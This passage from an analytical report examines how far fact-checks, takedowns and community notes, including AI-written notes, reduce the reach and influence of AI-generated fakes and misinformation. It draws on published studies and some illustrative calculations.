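Events since then have mostly supported them on elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the predicted effects of AI on the 2024 elections did not happen. They cite an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. According to the magazine Government Technology, the UK's Alan Turing Institute studied more than 100 national elections, found AI interference in only 19, and saw no clear sign that results had departed significantly from what polls predicted. The comparison with polls is weak evidence about small effects, though, since polls are often wrong by a few points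 and may already reflect a fake that circulated before they were taken.

The lack of visible damage could also be because the responses worked. Axios' *The AI-generated disinformation dystopia that wasn't* credits news outlets and platforms with getting better at debunking fakes quickly. For example, after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, several outlets soon exposed a doctored picture of smiling Secret Service agents. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that misinformation is rare in rich democracies thanks to journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals, so their argument doesn't imply that societies could safely stop responding. To find out whether the responses prevented damage, researchers would need to compare corrected fakes with similar ones that nobody corrected, which are the ones they are least likely to notice.

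The sceptics also limit their own case. Most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they accept that the effects could be larger elsewhere. They treat scams and non-consensual pornography as separate problems that alarm about misinformation might overshadow. Their argument therefore gives no reason to think that responses to the FBI's fraud cases have little harm to reduce.

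Another possible harm is too gradual to see in any single incident. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries less about AI swinging elections than about people losing trust in governments and news media that use AI carelessly. Nobody could measure how much one debunk reduces that loss of trust.

### Two persuasion experiments from 2026

Newer research shows that AI can be far more persuasive than political adverts usually are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed a policy in text with an AI system or a human, and AI changed their views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI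 raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which were inaccurate. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. But the donations had already gone to the charity, just as money sent to a scammer would already have gone to the scammer, so fading persuasion does not undo the damage from what people did while it lasted.

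Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot for their own purposes. After a month of ordinary use, they assigned the voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each voter's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

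Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale combining three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, so the open conversation had about ten times the effect.

The covert message had a smaller effect than the open conversation partly because four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Among those it reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average but a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

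The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while a covert mention might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for such a mention in the last 24 hours, the average effect was 0.099 standard deviations. The fading of the effect over time therefore probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

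The two experiments are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much AI changes people's views in conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes, while Velez and colleagues measured how rarely such conversations happen unprompted. Neither tested fake images or videos. A political fake in a feed is probably closer to the covert mention, since most people scroll past it, although a convincing photograph can change a belief faster than an argument can. An investment scam is closer to the open conversation, because its victims have chosen to reply and the scammer may talk to them for weeks.

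Small effects could still matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues point out, but they are so hard to detect that votes are almost useless for judging a response. If a fake moved opinion by 1 point and a debunk removed half of that, the precision of the Velez experiment implies that researchers would need about 150,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

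## How much harm is left to prevent when the response arrives

Researchers who count views and researchers who test beliefs disagree most sharply about delay. A label added after nearly everyone has seen a fake can prevent almost no views, but a correction sent to those same viewers can still change their minds a week later. A database that records takedowns only as yes or no doesn't distinguish one made after an hour from one made after a month. Evaluators need to know how quickly fakes reach their audience to judge how much a delay matters.

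### The exposure curve

Most posts get views quickly at first and then more slowly. An exposure curve shows what share of its eventual views a post has had at each moment after posting, and the half-life is the time it takes to reach half. A response can't reduce a post's lifetime views by more than the share still to come when it arrives.

Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, used Twitter's newly public view counts to measure how quickly tweets gather views. They requested the counts of about 5,000 tweets 1,000 times over eleven hours, and again after a day. Tweets took a median of 79.5 minutes and a mean of 131.6 minutes to reach half of their first day's views.

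"The Half-Life of a Tweet" concludes that about 95% of tweets gain no relevant number of views after 24 hours, which is a little strong. Between one day and three days after posting, about a third of the tweets it compared gained more than 10% in views, and 5.5% gained more than half. Most of the tweets also had far fewer views than a viral fake, with a median of seven after half an hour in one sample.

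Posts on other platforms have longer half-lives. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, quote 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. Their figure for Twitter is 24 minutes, less than a third of Pfeffer's median, so half-lives are rough guides at best.

Suppose a fake would eventually get a million views. The table shows how many of them a takedown would prevent on three invented curves.

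| Takedown after | Half-life 80 minutes, steady fade | Half-life 80 minutes, long tail | Half-life 20 hours, steady fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 595,000 | 535,000 | 966,000 |
| 10 hours | 5,500 | 248,000 | 707,000 |
| 30 hours | 0 | 110,000 | 354,000 |

With a steady fade, the views still to come halve with every half-life that passes. The long-tailed curve is logarithmic, a shape that fitted many of the tweets in Pfeffer's study. After t hours, the share of views already gathered is

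ln(1 + 39t) ÷ ln(1 + 39 × 72)

where 72 means that the views stop after three days, and 39 sets the half-life at 80 minutes.

The first two curves have the same half-life, but a takedown after ten hours prevents 45 times as many views on the long-tailed one. A half-life therefore doesn't show whether a response came too late, because it doesn't measure when the second half of the views occurs. A milder response prevents much less at any hour. If a community note appeared after ten hours and cut later views by 13.5%, the average that Slaughter and colleagues found on X, it would prevent about 34,000 views on the long-tailed curve.

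Fakes that attract a response probably keep drawing views for longer than ordinary tweets. In Slaughter's data, posts still had 41% of their views to come when their notes appeared, often many hours after posting. Judging by the typical tweet's half-life therefore underestimates how much responses to popular fakes can achieve.

### When posts lead to more posts

An exposure curve follows one post, but a fake also spreads through the posts it prompts. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled this spread with a self-exciting process, in which each post can trigger more posts.

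Let n be the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly triggers if nobody removes it. Those posts trigger others in turn, so the expected total is 1 + n + n² and so on, which adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − n) when n is below 1. If moderators remove each post after a fixed time, it triggers only m others first, and the total falls to 1 ÷ (1 − m). The proportion of harmful posts prevented is then

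(n − m) ÷ (1 − m)

Suppose each post is removed after it has triggered three quarters of the posts it otherwise would. If each post would have directly triggered 0.8 others on average, removal lowers that to 0.6 and the expected total from 5 posts to 2.5, a cut of 50%. If each would have triggered 0.4, removal lowers that to 0.3 and the total from 1.67 to 1.43, a cut of 14%. Removal at the same point prevents a larger share of posts when the fake is more contagious, because each prevented post would have led to more others.

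Schneider and Rizoiu estimated n and the half-life from tweets posted under two hashtags in the second half of 2022. For #climatescam, the median n was 0.75 and the median half-life was about 7.5 minutes. For #americafirst, they were 0.44 and 14 minutes. Removal after 24 hours would prevent 29% of harmful posts under #climatescam and 13% under #americafirst. The half-life here is the time a post takes to trigger half of its direct offspring, so it isn't comparable with one based on views.

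By the same formula, only about 14% of the posts that a #climatescam post directly triggers come after 24 hours. Removal cuts the total by twice that share only because, in the model, moderators remove every harmful post in the chain, each 24 hours after it appears. If they removed only the original post, the cut would be about 10%. The larger cut therefore depends on a sustained effort against a whole falsehood, and evaluators shouldn't apply it to the takedown of one post. The model also counts posts regardless of their audience, and many tweets under either hashtag expressed opinions that nobody could fact-check.

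### Removals on Facebook around the Capitol riot

Evidence from real removals is less encouraging. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) used public Facebook posts by 2,551 American news publishers and commentators. The data happened to cover the weeks around 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. The researchers checked daily for missing posts and found 10,811 removed posts, 3,497 of which disappeared along with their whole page.

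They then estimated how many likes, comments and shares each post would have received if it had stayed up. For each page, they calculated the average engagement that its surviving posts gained at each age, with a separate curve for viral posts. They counted the further engagement predicted by the curve after a post was last seen as the engagement that its removal prevented. When they tested the method on 10,000 posts that had never been removed, the estimated total was off by 3.2% for ordinary posts and 4.5% for viral ones.

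Posts gathered 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. In the three weeks before the riot period, the median removed post was last seen 21 hours after publication, and removals prevented 21.2% of predicted engagement, compared with 25.8% in the week of the riot.

From 12 January, Facebook seems to have applied new rules to old posts. Nearly half of the posts removed individually over the next four days were more than 30 hours old, and removing those prevented 0.6% of their predicted engagement. Facebook's removals roughly tripled, from 183 a day to 575, while the share of engagement they prevented fell to 14.9%.

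Before the riot period, only 61 of the 3,843 removed posts were viral, but they had drawn 45% of the engagement. Removing a viral post prevented about 7,300 interactions on average, compared with 151 for an ordinary post. However, viral posts stayed up slightly longer before removal.

The estimates have errors in both directions. A post could have stayed up for almost a day after it was last seen, which makes removals look more effective than they were. But the daily checks could miss posts that Facebook removed within hours and could not detect any it blocked before publication, so the average leaves out the quickest responses. The researchers also could not confirm why a post had disappeared. Some publishers may have deleted their own posts, and not every removed post was false.

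### Removal delays in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, including when the content was posted and when they acted on it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a year of these reports to study content that platforms removed as illegal, excluding X because its data looked suspicious.

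| Platform | Reports in 2024 | Expected delay before removal |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The expected delay is the average from a fitted curve that assumes a constant chance of removal each day. Some items stayed up far longer than the curve predicts, so the researchers call these figures optimistic. The delay also varies widely by kind of content. On TikTok, it was one day for material endangering children and 54 days for fraud. About nine in ten of YouTube's reports concerned copyright, so its 286-day average is weak evidence of how quickly it removes a deepfake.

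To test how such delays affect exposure, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 10,006 accounts, with 1.8 million links taken from real Twitter data. At each step, accounts post something new, reshare something from their feeds or do nothing. Each illegal post has a fixed chance of removal at each step, chosen to give the delay being tested, and a removed post disappears from every feed. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times for each delay and compared the results with 70 runs without removals.

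When the expected delay was under about nine hours, removal cut the amount of illegal content in feeds, its views and the number of users it reached by roughly 95 to 100%. With an average delay of a day, views and reach fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal did not noticeably reduce the amount of illegal content in circulation. The delays on TikTok and Facebook fall between nine hours and 46 days, while those on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are longer than 46 days.

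A 60% cut for a one-day delay is almost three times what Goldstein's team estimated for Facebook, where the median removed post lasted 21 hours. One reason is that the simulation's one-day delay is an average that includes many quick removals. With a constant chance of removal, 31% of posts are gone within nine hours, whereas Goldstein's daily checks would have missed some of the fastest removals. The simulation also takes its follower network, activity levels and delays from data, but the model itself determines how quickly a post spreads and fades. The simulated accounts see only what the people they follow have shared, which leaves out the recommendations that show many videos to strangers.

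The results also concern illegal content, and most AI fakes are legal. Truong's team assumed that illegal posts are as appealing as any others, so the simulation would understate the harm from delay for a fake that people are unusually keen to share. The most useful result for fakes is the general pattern that most of the benefit disappears as the delay grows from a few hours to a few days.

In 2024, most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours between receiving a notice and making a decision. Most long delays therefore probably occur before anyone flags the content, and a legal deadline that starts with the notice would do little to shorten them.

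### The wait for a community note

A community note needs someone to write it and then enough raters to agree on it. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) timed both stages for 30,791 English-language notes written on health posts on X up to August 2025.

| | Post to first note | First note to first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter, within | 3.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Median | 10.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
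| Slowest tenth, at least | 49.1 hours | 76.4 hours |

The medians add up to 17.6 hours, at which point about 18% of the views in the long-tailed curve above are still to come. These medians cover only notes that received a verdict, whether helpful or unhelpful. The other 87.9% of notes never received enough agreement for a verdict, so readers never saw them.

Ordinary users usually dispute a misleading post in the replies long before anyone writes a Community Note. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, used a language model to search 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts for ones that disputed the post with a reason or evidence. The median time to the first was six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours to the first note, and 99.4% of the posts had such a reply before their first note.

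The six-minute estimate is probably too low. The classifier was wrong on about 9% of the replies in a small test, and the posts averaged some 1,200 replies, so the earliest reply it labeled a correction may often have been mislabeled. It also counted attempted corrections whether or not they were right. Of the replies that linked to a fact-checking site, a stricter criterion, about half came before the first note.

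Even a correct early reply helps only the people who open the replies and find it. Commenters said that the Haifa video was AI-generated, and Meta still took no action. The replies may be more useful for helping platforms decide which posts to review first, since the median post had about 15 of them by the time of the typical first note.

### Letting AI write the notes

X tried to shorten the first stage by letting outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, which the usual raters then judge. It opened the program in July 2025 and admitted the first AI writer that September. By May 2026, according to Indicator, eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes.

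Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025 and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Two thirds of the human notes came first, because X then gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it. Raters preferred the AI notes on average, particularly on health and conspiracy theories, but the advantage was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. That may be because authoritative sources exist for health claims, whereas nobody may yet have written about a new fake video.

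The R Street Institute evaluation, published in June 2026, covers the first seven months of AI-written notes. AI notes were about twice as likely as human notes to be shown (18.0% against 8.9%), but they didn't reach a verdict significantly faster. The median time from submission to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. The wait for both kinds of note shortened to about five hours by early 2026.

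X has since given AI writers posts sooner. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) describes four feeds of posts that may need a note. A post enters the smallest feed after several requests for a note, and the median post is ten hours old when it arrives. A post enters the largest feed after a single sign of doubt, such as a user asking the chatbot Grok whether a claim is true. The median post in that feed is about three hours old when it arrives, and a tenth arrive within nine minutes of being posted. When X's own AI writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, X's writer was first 60% of the time.

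The authors work on Community Notes, and they don't report how long after posting their notes appeared. If the writing takes minutes, a rough estimate is eight hours, with three for the post to reach the AI writer and five for the raters. On the long-tailed curve, 28% of views come after the first eight hours, compared with 18% after 17.6 hours. A note that cut later views by 13.5% would prevent 3.7% of lifetime views instead of 2.4%. Early notes also tend to cut engagement by more, so the real gain could be larger.

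Coverage has improved more clearly than speed. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after the first AI writer joined, and for 42% of posts with a visible note, only AI writers had proposed notes.

Most of the remaining delay comes from waiting for ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. The scoring system treats a note with few ratings as if it also had about nine neutral ones giving it no credit, so even a note that raters like has to wait for more ratings. Among older notes held back only by a lack of ratings, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

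Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. He replayed this rule on 857,256 notes and found that it would have published the notes accepted by both the rule and X's current system a median of 0.9 hours earlier. The mean gain was 9.3 hours, because a minority of notes wait a very long time under the current system. The median gain would barely change the number of views prevented for a typical fake, but the rule could prevent more views of fakes whose notes now take days.

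### What a late response can still do

A falsehood can keep spreading after any one post that carries it has stopped circulating. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) tracked 430 false or misleading stories about the 2020 US election on Twitter. 40% of the posts about a story came during its largest wave, and 25% came afterwards. A response that came just after the largest wave could still affect a quarter of the posts.

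Their simulations also suggest that a platform can still limit the spread of a whole story several hours after it takes off. Blocking every post about a story after 30 minutes cut its total spread by 93.8%, and blocking after four hours still cut it by 55.6%. In the model, a platform can find every matching post, which is optimistic, and the effect was far smaller when the platform acted on only a fifth of the stories.

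A late response to one copy can speed up the response to the next. X already copies Community Notes to other posts with the same image, and any platform that has identified a fake can look for re-uploads. Published debunks can also be used as evidence in later notes. The R Street Institute found that AI note writers often cite Reuters, Snopes and AFP Fact Check, so a debunk that appeared too late for the first video may allow an accurate note on a later copy. An evaluator who only compares views of the original before and after the debunk would miss this benefit.

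Slower platforms also leave more time to respond. A YouTube video with a half-life of 8.8 days would still have more than half of its views to come after a week. Counting only future views leaves out people who have already seen the fake, although a notification could reach them at any time. The correction needs to reach them before they act, which may be minutes later for a trader and months later for a voter.

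None of this helps much when a fake does all its damage within hours.

### The cost of acting quickly

Moderators make more mistakes when they decide in minutes than when they wait for evidence. Suppose a platform reviews 100 suspicious videos, half of them fake, and each would follow the long-tailed curve to a million views. Its moderators judge 90% correctly after one hour and 98% after ten hours.

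| | Views of fakes prevented | Views of genuine videos lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove after 1 hour | 24.1 million | 2.7 million |
| Remove after 10 hours | 12.2 million | 0.2 million |

Acting early prevents about twice as many views of fakes as acting later, and suppresses about eleven times as many views of genuine footage. That might be worthwhile during a riot. But if only 10 of the 100 videos were fake, removing videos after one hour would suppress as many views of genuine videos as of fakes. These numbers are invented, but the second case may be more realistic in the first hours of a war, when most alarming footage is new and unverified.

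Legal deadlines add to the pressure on platforms to remove content. Germany and Austria used to require platforms to take down obviously illegal content within 24 hours. Truong and colleagues explain that the risk of a fine for acting late gives platforms a reason to delete anything doubtful. France passed a similar law, the Loi Avia, but the country's Constitutional Council struck down the deadline because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge. The Digital Services Act requires platforms only to act "expeditiously", although Schneider and Rizoiu treated 24 hours as the EU's limit.

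There is little good evidence on how many removals are wrong. Truong's team cites a study by the Future of Free Speech project, which followed comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were legal. These figures are not error rates, because some users had deleted their own comments and platforms may remove legal content that breaks their rules.

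In half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes in the R Street data, the rater's reason was that the post didn't need a note, often because it was a joke. Publishing notes on less evidence would make them easier to manipulate. Under Laprevotte's rule, five coordinated accounts could push through 17.7% of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0% now, although a single account would find it harder to block a good note.

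Platforms can avoid part of this trade-off by slowing a post's spread while somebody checks it. In Bak-Coleman's simulations, making a story 10% less contagious after four hours cut the total number of posts by 45%, almost as much as blocking it completely. Nobody has confirmed this result on a real platform, and it depends on small reductions compounding as they do in the model. But if a platform slows a genuine video by mistake, the video loses some of its audience for a few hours and the platform can reverse the decision, whereas taking down real footage from a war may remove the only copy.

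## Which fakes are corrected, and who sees the correction

Quick, convincing corrections can still do little, because most fakes are never corrected and the people who read a correction are often not the people who saw the fake. Experiments on belief can't detect either problem, since the researchers choose the fake and make sure participants see the correction. *Trust the crowd*, which reports one such experiment, warns that its findings assume guaranteed exposure. View counts show how many times people watched a debunk, but not whether those people had seen the fake.

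### Coverage, audience ratio and overlap

Three quantities describe how well corrections reach the people who need them. Coverage is the share of fakes, or of copies of one fake, that receive any response. The audience ratio is the number of people who saw the correction divided by the number who saw the fake. Overlap is the share of the fake's viewers who also saw the correction.

Suppose 1,000 people see a fake video. A popular news site publishes a debunk, and the platform separately notifies some of the video's viewers.

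| | Debunk on a news site | Notice from the platform |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the fake | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who saw the correction | 800 | 100 |
| People who saw both | 40 | 95 |
| Audience ratio | 80% | 10% |
| Overlap | 4% | 9.5% |
| Reach gap (saw the fake but not the correction) | 960 | 905 |

The debunk's audience ratio was eight times the notice's, but the notice reached more than twice as many of the people who might have believed the video. The 760 people who read only the debunk had no false belief to correct, though they may still benefit if they see the video later.

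A small audience ratio proves that the overlap is small, because the people who saw both can't outnumber those who saw the correction. A large ratio only sets an upper limit, so with a ratio of 80%, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

Coverage also depends on how evaluators count. If ten fakes circulate, one with 910,000 viewers and nine with 10,000 each, a fact-checker who debunks only the largest has covered 10% of the fakes but 91% of the viewing. Weighting by audience gives the more useful figure, and it combines with the overlap in a simple product:

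share of all viewers corrected = coverage weighted by audience × average overlap

If the fakes that fact-checkers correct account for half of all viewing of fakes, and 5% of those viewers see the matching fact-check, the corrections reach 2.5% of everyone who saw a fake. A correction that lowers belief by 20 percentage points in an experiment would then lower it by an average of half a point across the whole audience.

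A correction attached to a post usually reaches only the people who see the post afterwards. For the X posts that Slaughter's team followed, at most about 41% of views could have included the correction.

### Fact-checks in the 2022 US midterms

*Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2026) gives the fullest measurement of how far fact-checks reach. It starts from 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated stories about the November 2022 US midterm elections, which a group of academic organisations documented on Twitter as they spread. Studies that start from fact-checkers' archives can't measure what share of such stories are fact-checked, because every claim in an archive has a fact-check.

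For each story, two researchers separately searched Google for matching fact-checks and kept only those from sources rated credible and unbiased. They found 164, which covered 63 of the 135 stories, or 47%. These stories accounted for 52% of the posts. The search could have missed an obscure fact-check, though few ordinary readers would have found it either. Some of the stories were unsubstantiated rather than false, so fact-checkers may have lacked the evidence for a verdict.

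Whether fact-checkers covered a story depended more on what it claimed than on how fast it spread. They covered all nine stories about supposedly improbable election results, but only six of the 32 about people being prevented from voting. Published returns make a statistical claim easy to check, but a voter's account of events at a polling station is harder to verify. Of the 26 stories with the most posts in their first day, 54% were fact-checked, compared with 45% of the rest. Fact-checkers covered 52% of right-leaning stories and only 21% of left-leaning ones, but Wack and colleagues found little evidence of political bias once they took account of the kind of claim.

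The median first fact-check appeared four days after the story did, when 79% of the posts were already up. Fact-checked stories accounted for 52% of all posts, so even if the fact-checks had stopped all further posts of those stories, they would have prevented only about 11% of the total (21% of 52%).

Fact-checks were also a tiny part of the conversation about the stories they covered. The researchers counted 12,510 posts that linked to one of the fact-checks and 1,045,373 other posts about the same stories, a ratio of 1.2%. The ratio differed widely between political camps. The table applies the paper's percentages to the paper's totals for right-leaning stories.

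| Who posted | Posts about the stories | Posts linking to a fact-check | Story posts per fact-check post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning users | 45,700 | 5,500 | 8 |
| Neutral users | 29,100 | 700 | 42 |
| Right-leaning users | 217,500 | 700 | 304 |

Left-leaning users posted most of the fact-checks, and right-leaning users posted most of the stories. Someone who mainly followed right-leaning accounts would probably have seen hundreds of posts about the stories for every fact-check.

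But these figures count posts, not readers, and some users did send fact-checks to people with different political leanings. Of the replies that contained a fact-check link, 43% were from left-leaning users to right-leaning ones, and another 20% were from neutral users to right-leaning ones. Those corrections reached at least the person being answered. The counts also leave out corrections without a link, and anything people read on the fact-checkers' own sites or heard on television.

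### Readers of a fake who also read its fact-check

To measure directly how many people see both a fake and its correction, researchers need to track the same people across both. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler did this in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, using the browsing records of 2,525 Americans in the weeks around the election. Of these, 111 had read at least one untrustworthy-site article that a fact-checker had debunked. Only three of the 111 (2.7%) also read the fact-check of that article.

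With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, but even 8% is low. The records covered visits to four fact-checking sites, so they would not include corrections people read in a newspaper or saw quoted on Facebook. They are also ten years old, and platforms have since begun attaching corrections to posts.

The same records show why a general measure of fact-checking's audience can mislead. About 44% of Americans visited an untrustworthy site in the period, and 25% visited a fact-checking site. If the two habits were unrelated, about 11% would have done both, but 18.6% did. People who read dubious articles were therefore more likely than others to read fact-checks, but they rarely read the one about the article they had seen.

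Surveys give higher figures. *Misinformation, Believability, and Vaccine Acceptance Over 40 Countries* (2021) asked people early in the COVID-19 pandemic which rumours and fact-checks they had seen. Nearly half had seen a fact-check of the most widespread rumour, which concerned drugs, and 40% had seen one about the weather. For each of the other rumours, the figure was a quarter or less. The paper concludes that fewer than half of the people who saw a rumour also saw its fact-check. It bases this on the relative sizes of the two audiences, which give the correct share only if everyone who saw a fact-check had also seen the rumour. People may also misremember what they saw, and the survey counted any official source that confirmed or denied a claim as a fact-check.

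*Trust the crowd* describes an analysis of more than 7 million Twitter users in the United States and India, in which mostly the platform's heaviest users came into contact with fact-checks. People who followed partisan news outlets, on either side, were less likely to follow fact-checkers. A debunk posted to a fact-checker's own followers will therefore tend to miss the audience that partisan fakes attract.

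### Which posts get a community note

Community notes avoid part of this problem because they appear on the post itself, but only if raters approve them. On 9 September 2026 Meta said it had begun testing its version in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta had pointed to the number of notes its American users produce, but Indicator checked how many posts debunked by professional fact-checkers also carried a note. It used Instagram and X posts that Agence France-Presse's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025.

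In *The trust-consensus paradox*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) examined 100 popular false posts from two crises in 2024. Fifty were about Hurricanes Helene and Milton and together had over 111 million views. The other 50 made false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump that July, and together had over 18 million.

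Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected posts from January and February 2026 under which someone had asked the chatbot Grok whether the claim was true, so ordinary users determined the sample.

| Posts examined | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|
| Instagram posts debunked by Agence France-Presse (Indicator) | 3.0% |
| X posts debunked by Agence France-Presse (Indicator) | 20.5% |
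| 50 false X posts about the hurricanes (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 10% |
| 50 false X posts about Trump's attacker (de la Fuente and colleagues) | just over 20% |
| 29,294 X posts that users asked Grok to check (Wack and Warren) | 3.3% |

The gap between Instagram and X is large, though the two sets contain different posts and X's programme is four years older, as Meta pointed out in reply. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta's claim about volume can still be true, because its users may write many notes on posts that fact-checkers never examined. But a count of notes doesn't show how many harmful fakes lack one.

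Outsiders can't properly check which fakes Meta corrects or who sees the corrections. The Oversight Board says in its opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, that Meta gave it only summary figures, in confidence. The Board still concluded that delays and the small number of published notes raise "serious doubts" about how well notes can deal with harmful misinformation.

The 3.3% is a share of all the posts that people questioned, many of which were accurate, so it is not a coverage rate for fakes. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true, and X doesn't display notes that confirm a post. Grok judged about 9,260 posts false and X displayed notes on 968 posts of all kinds, so no more than about a tenth of the posts judged false can have had one. Weighting by likes raises the share of all questioned posts with a visible note from 3.3% to 5.3%, so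 notes slightly favoured more popular posts.

Grok answered 30,390 of these requests, about thirty for every post with a visible note. The person who receives an answer has almost always just read the post containing the fake. But that person was already doubtful, and few others see the answer unless they open the replies.

Notes also have trouble correcting falsehoods that one political side strongly believes, even when the evidence is clear, because raters must agree across political lines. De la Fuente and her co-authors reviewed the 25 proposed notes on the 2024 US elections that had drawn the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate and necessary, but X had published only two. The same report describes an influencer who asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down a note on a hurricane conspiracy theory. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note later disappeared.

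Whether a claim is corrected depends on how hard it is to check, as well as on politics. Bruns (2026), in *Patterns in Fact-Checking for Community Notes on Xitter*, summarises a conference talk in which Wack reported that only 4.6% of claims that were plausible but hard to check received a note. Similarly, professional fact-checkers covered few of the stories about voters being turned away during the midterms. If people are most likely to believe plausible claims, both systems are weakest where a correction would be most useful.

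In *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies published between 2022 and 2025 and rated professional and community fact-checking as low, moderate or high on trust, scalability and impact. They rated professional fact-checking higher on trust, community fact-checking higher on scalability, and both moderate on impact.

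The review's scalability category combines how many claims a system can process with how widely its corrections spread, so a high rating could mean either that notes cover many posts or that many people see them. The review makes this distinction, reporting that many notes never appear and some appear too late. Three researchers arrived at the ratings through discussion, and 13 of the 21 studies concerned X's notes or their pilot version. One of the review's recommendations follows from the difference between coverage and overlap. It recommends that platforms report how many corrections they produce, what proportion of notes become visible, and how often users see corrections.

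### AI fakes among the posts with notes

Most research so far covers falsehoods of every kind. To look at AI fakes separately, Chrysidis and colleagues built CONVEX, a dataset drawn from five years of proposed notes on X. It pairs just over 152,000 notes with posts containing misleading images or videos. Keywords and an AI model sorted the media into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated, and their labels matched those of human checkers on 87% to 95% of a sample.

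Miscaptioned footage was far more common (60% of the image entries and 76% of the video entries), but the AI fakes drew more attention. The researchers called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. They divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts, so a result of 1 means that posts in that category go viral at the same rate as posts overall.

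| | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated: viral share ÷ overall share | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Miscaptioned: viral share ÷ overall share | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AI-generated: median hours to first note | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| Miscaptioned: median hours to first note | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| AI-generated: posts on which a note reached a verdict | 30.5% | 36.2% |
| Miscaptioned: posts on which a note reached a verdict | 28.4% | 29.5% |

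AI-generated images were 56% more common among viral posts than among the rest of the dataset. An evaluator who counted each fake once would therefore underrate the importance of covering them. Their first note also took about two hours longer to appear. People tended to like these posts rather than reply to them, which would leave fewer corrections in the replies too.

Once a post had a note, however, raters agreed more readily if the post was AI-generated than if it was miscaptioned, a difference that was clear for videos and small for images. The verdict can also be that a note is unhelpful, and readers never see those notes. Raters found 81% of the notes on AI videos helpful, against 71% for miscaptioned videos. If those shares apply to the posts with a verdict, roughly 29% of AI videos in the dataset had a visible note, compared with 21% of miscaptioned ones.

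Chrysidis and his colleagues suggest that AI videos contain visible errors that people of any political view can check, and that note writers can cite detection tools. The advantage may not last, because the detectors they tested in the same paper became steadily worse at telling recent AI images from real ones.

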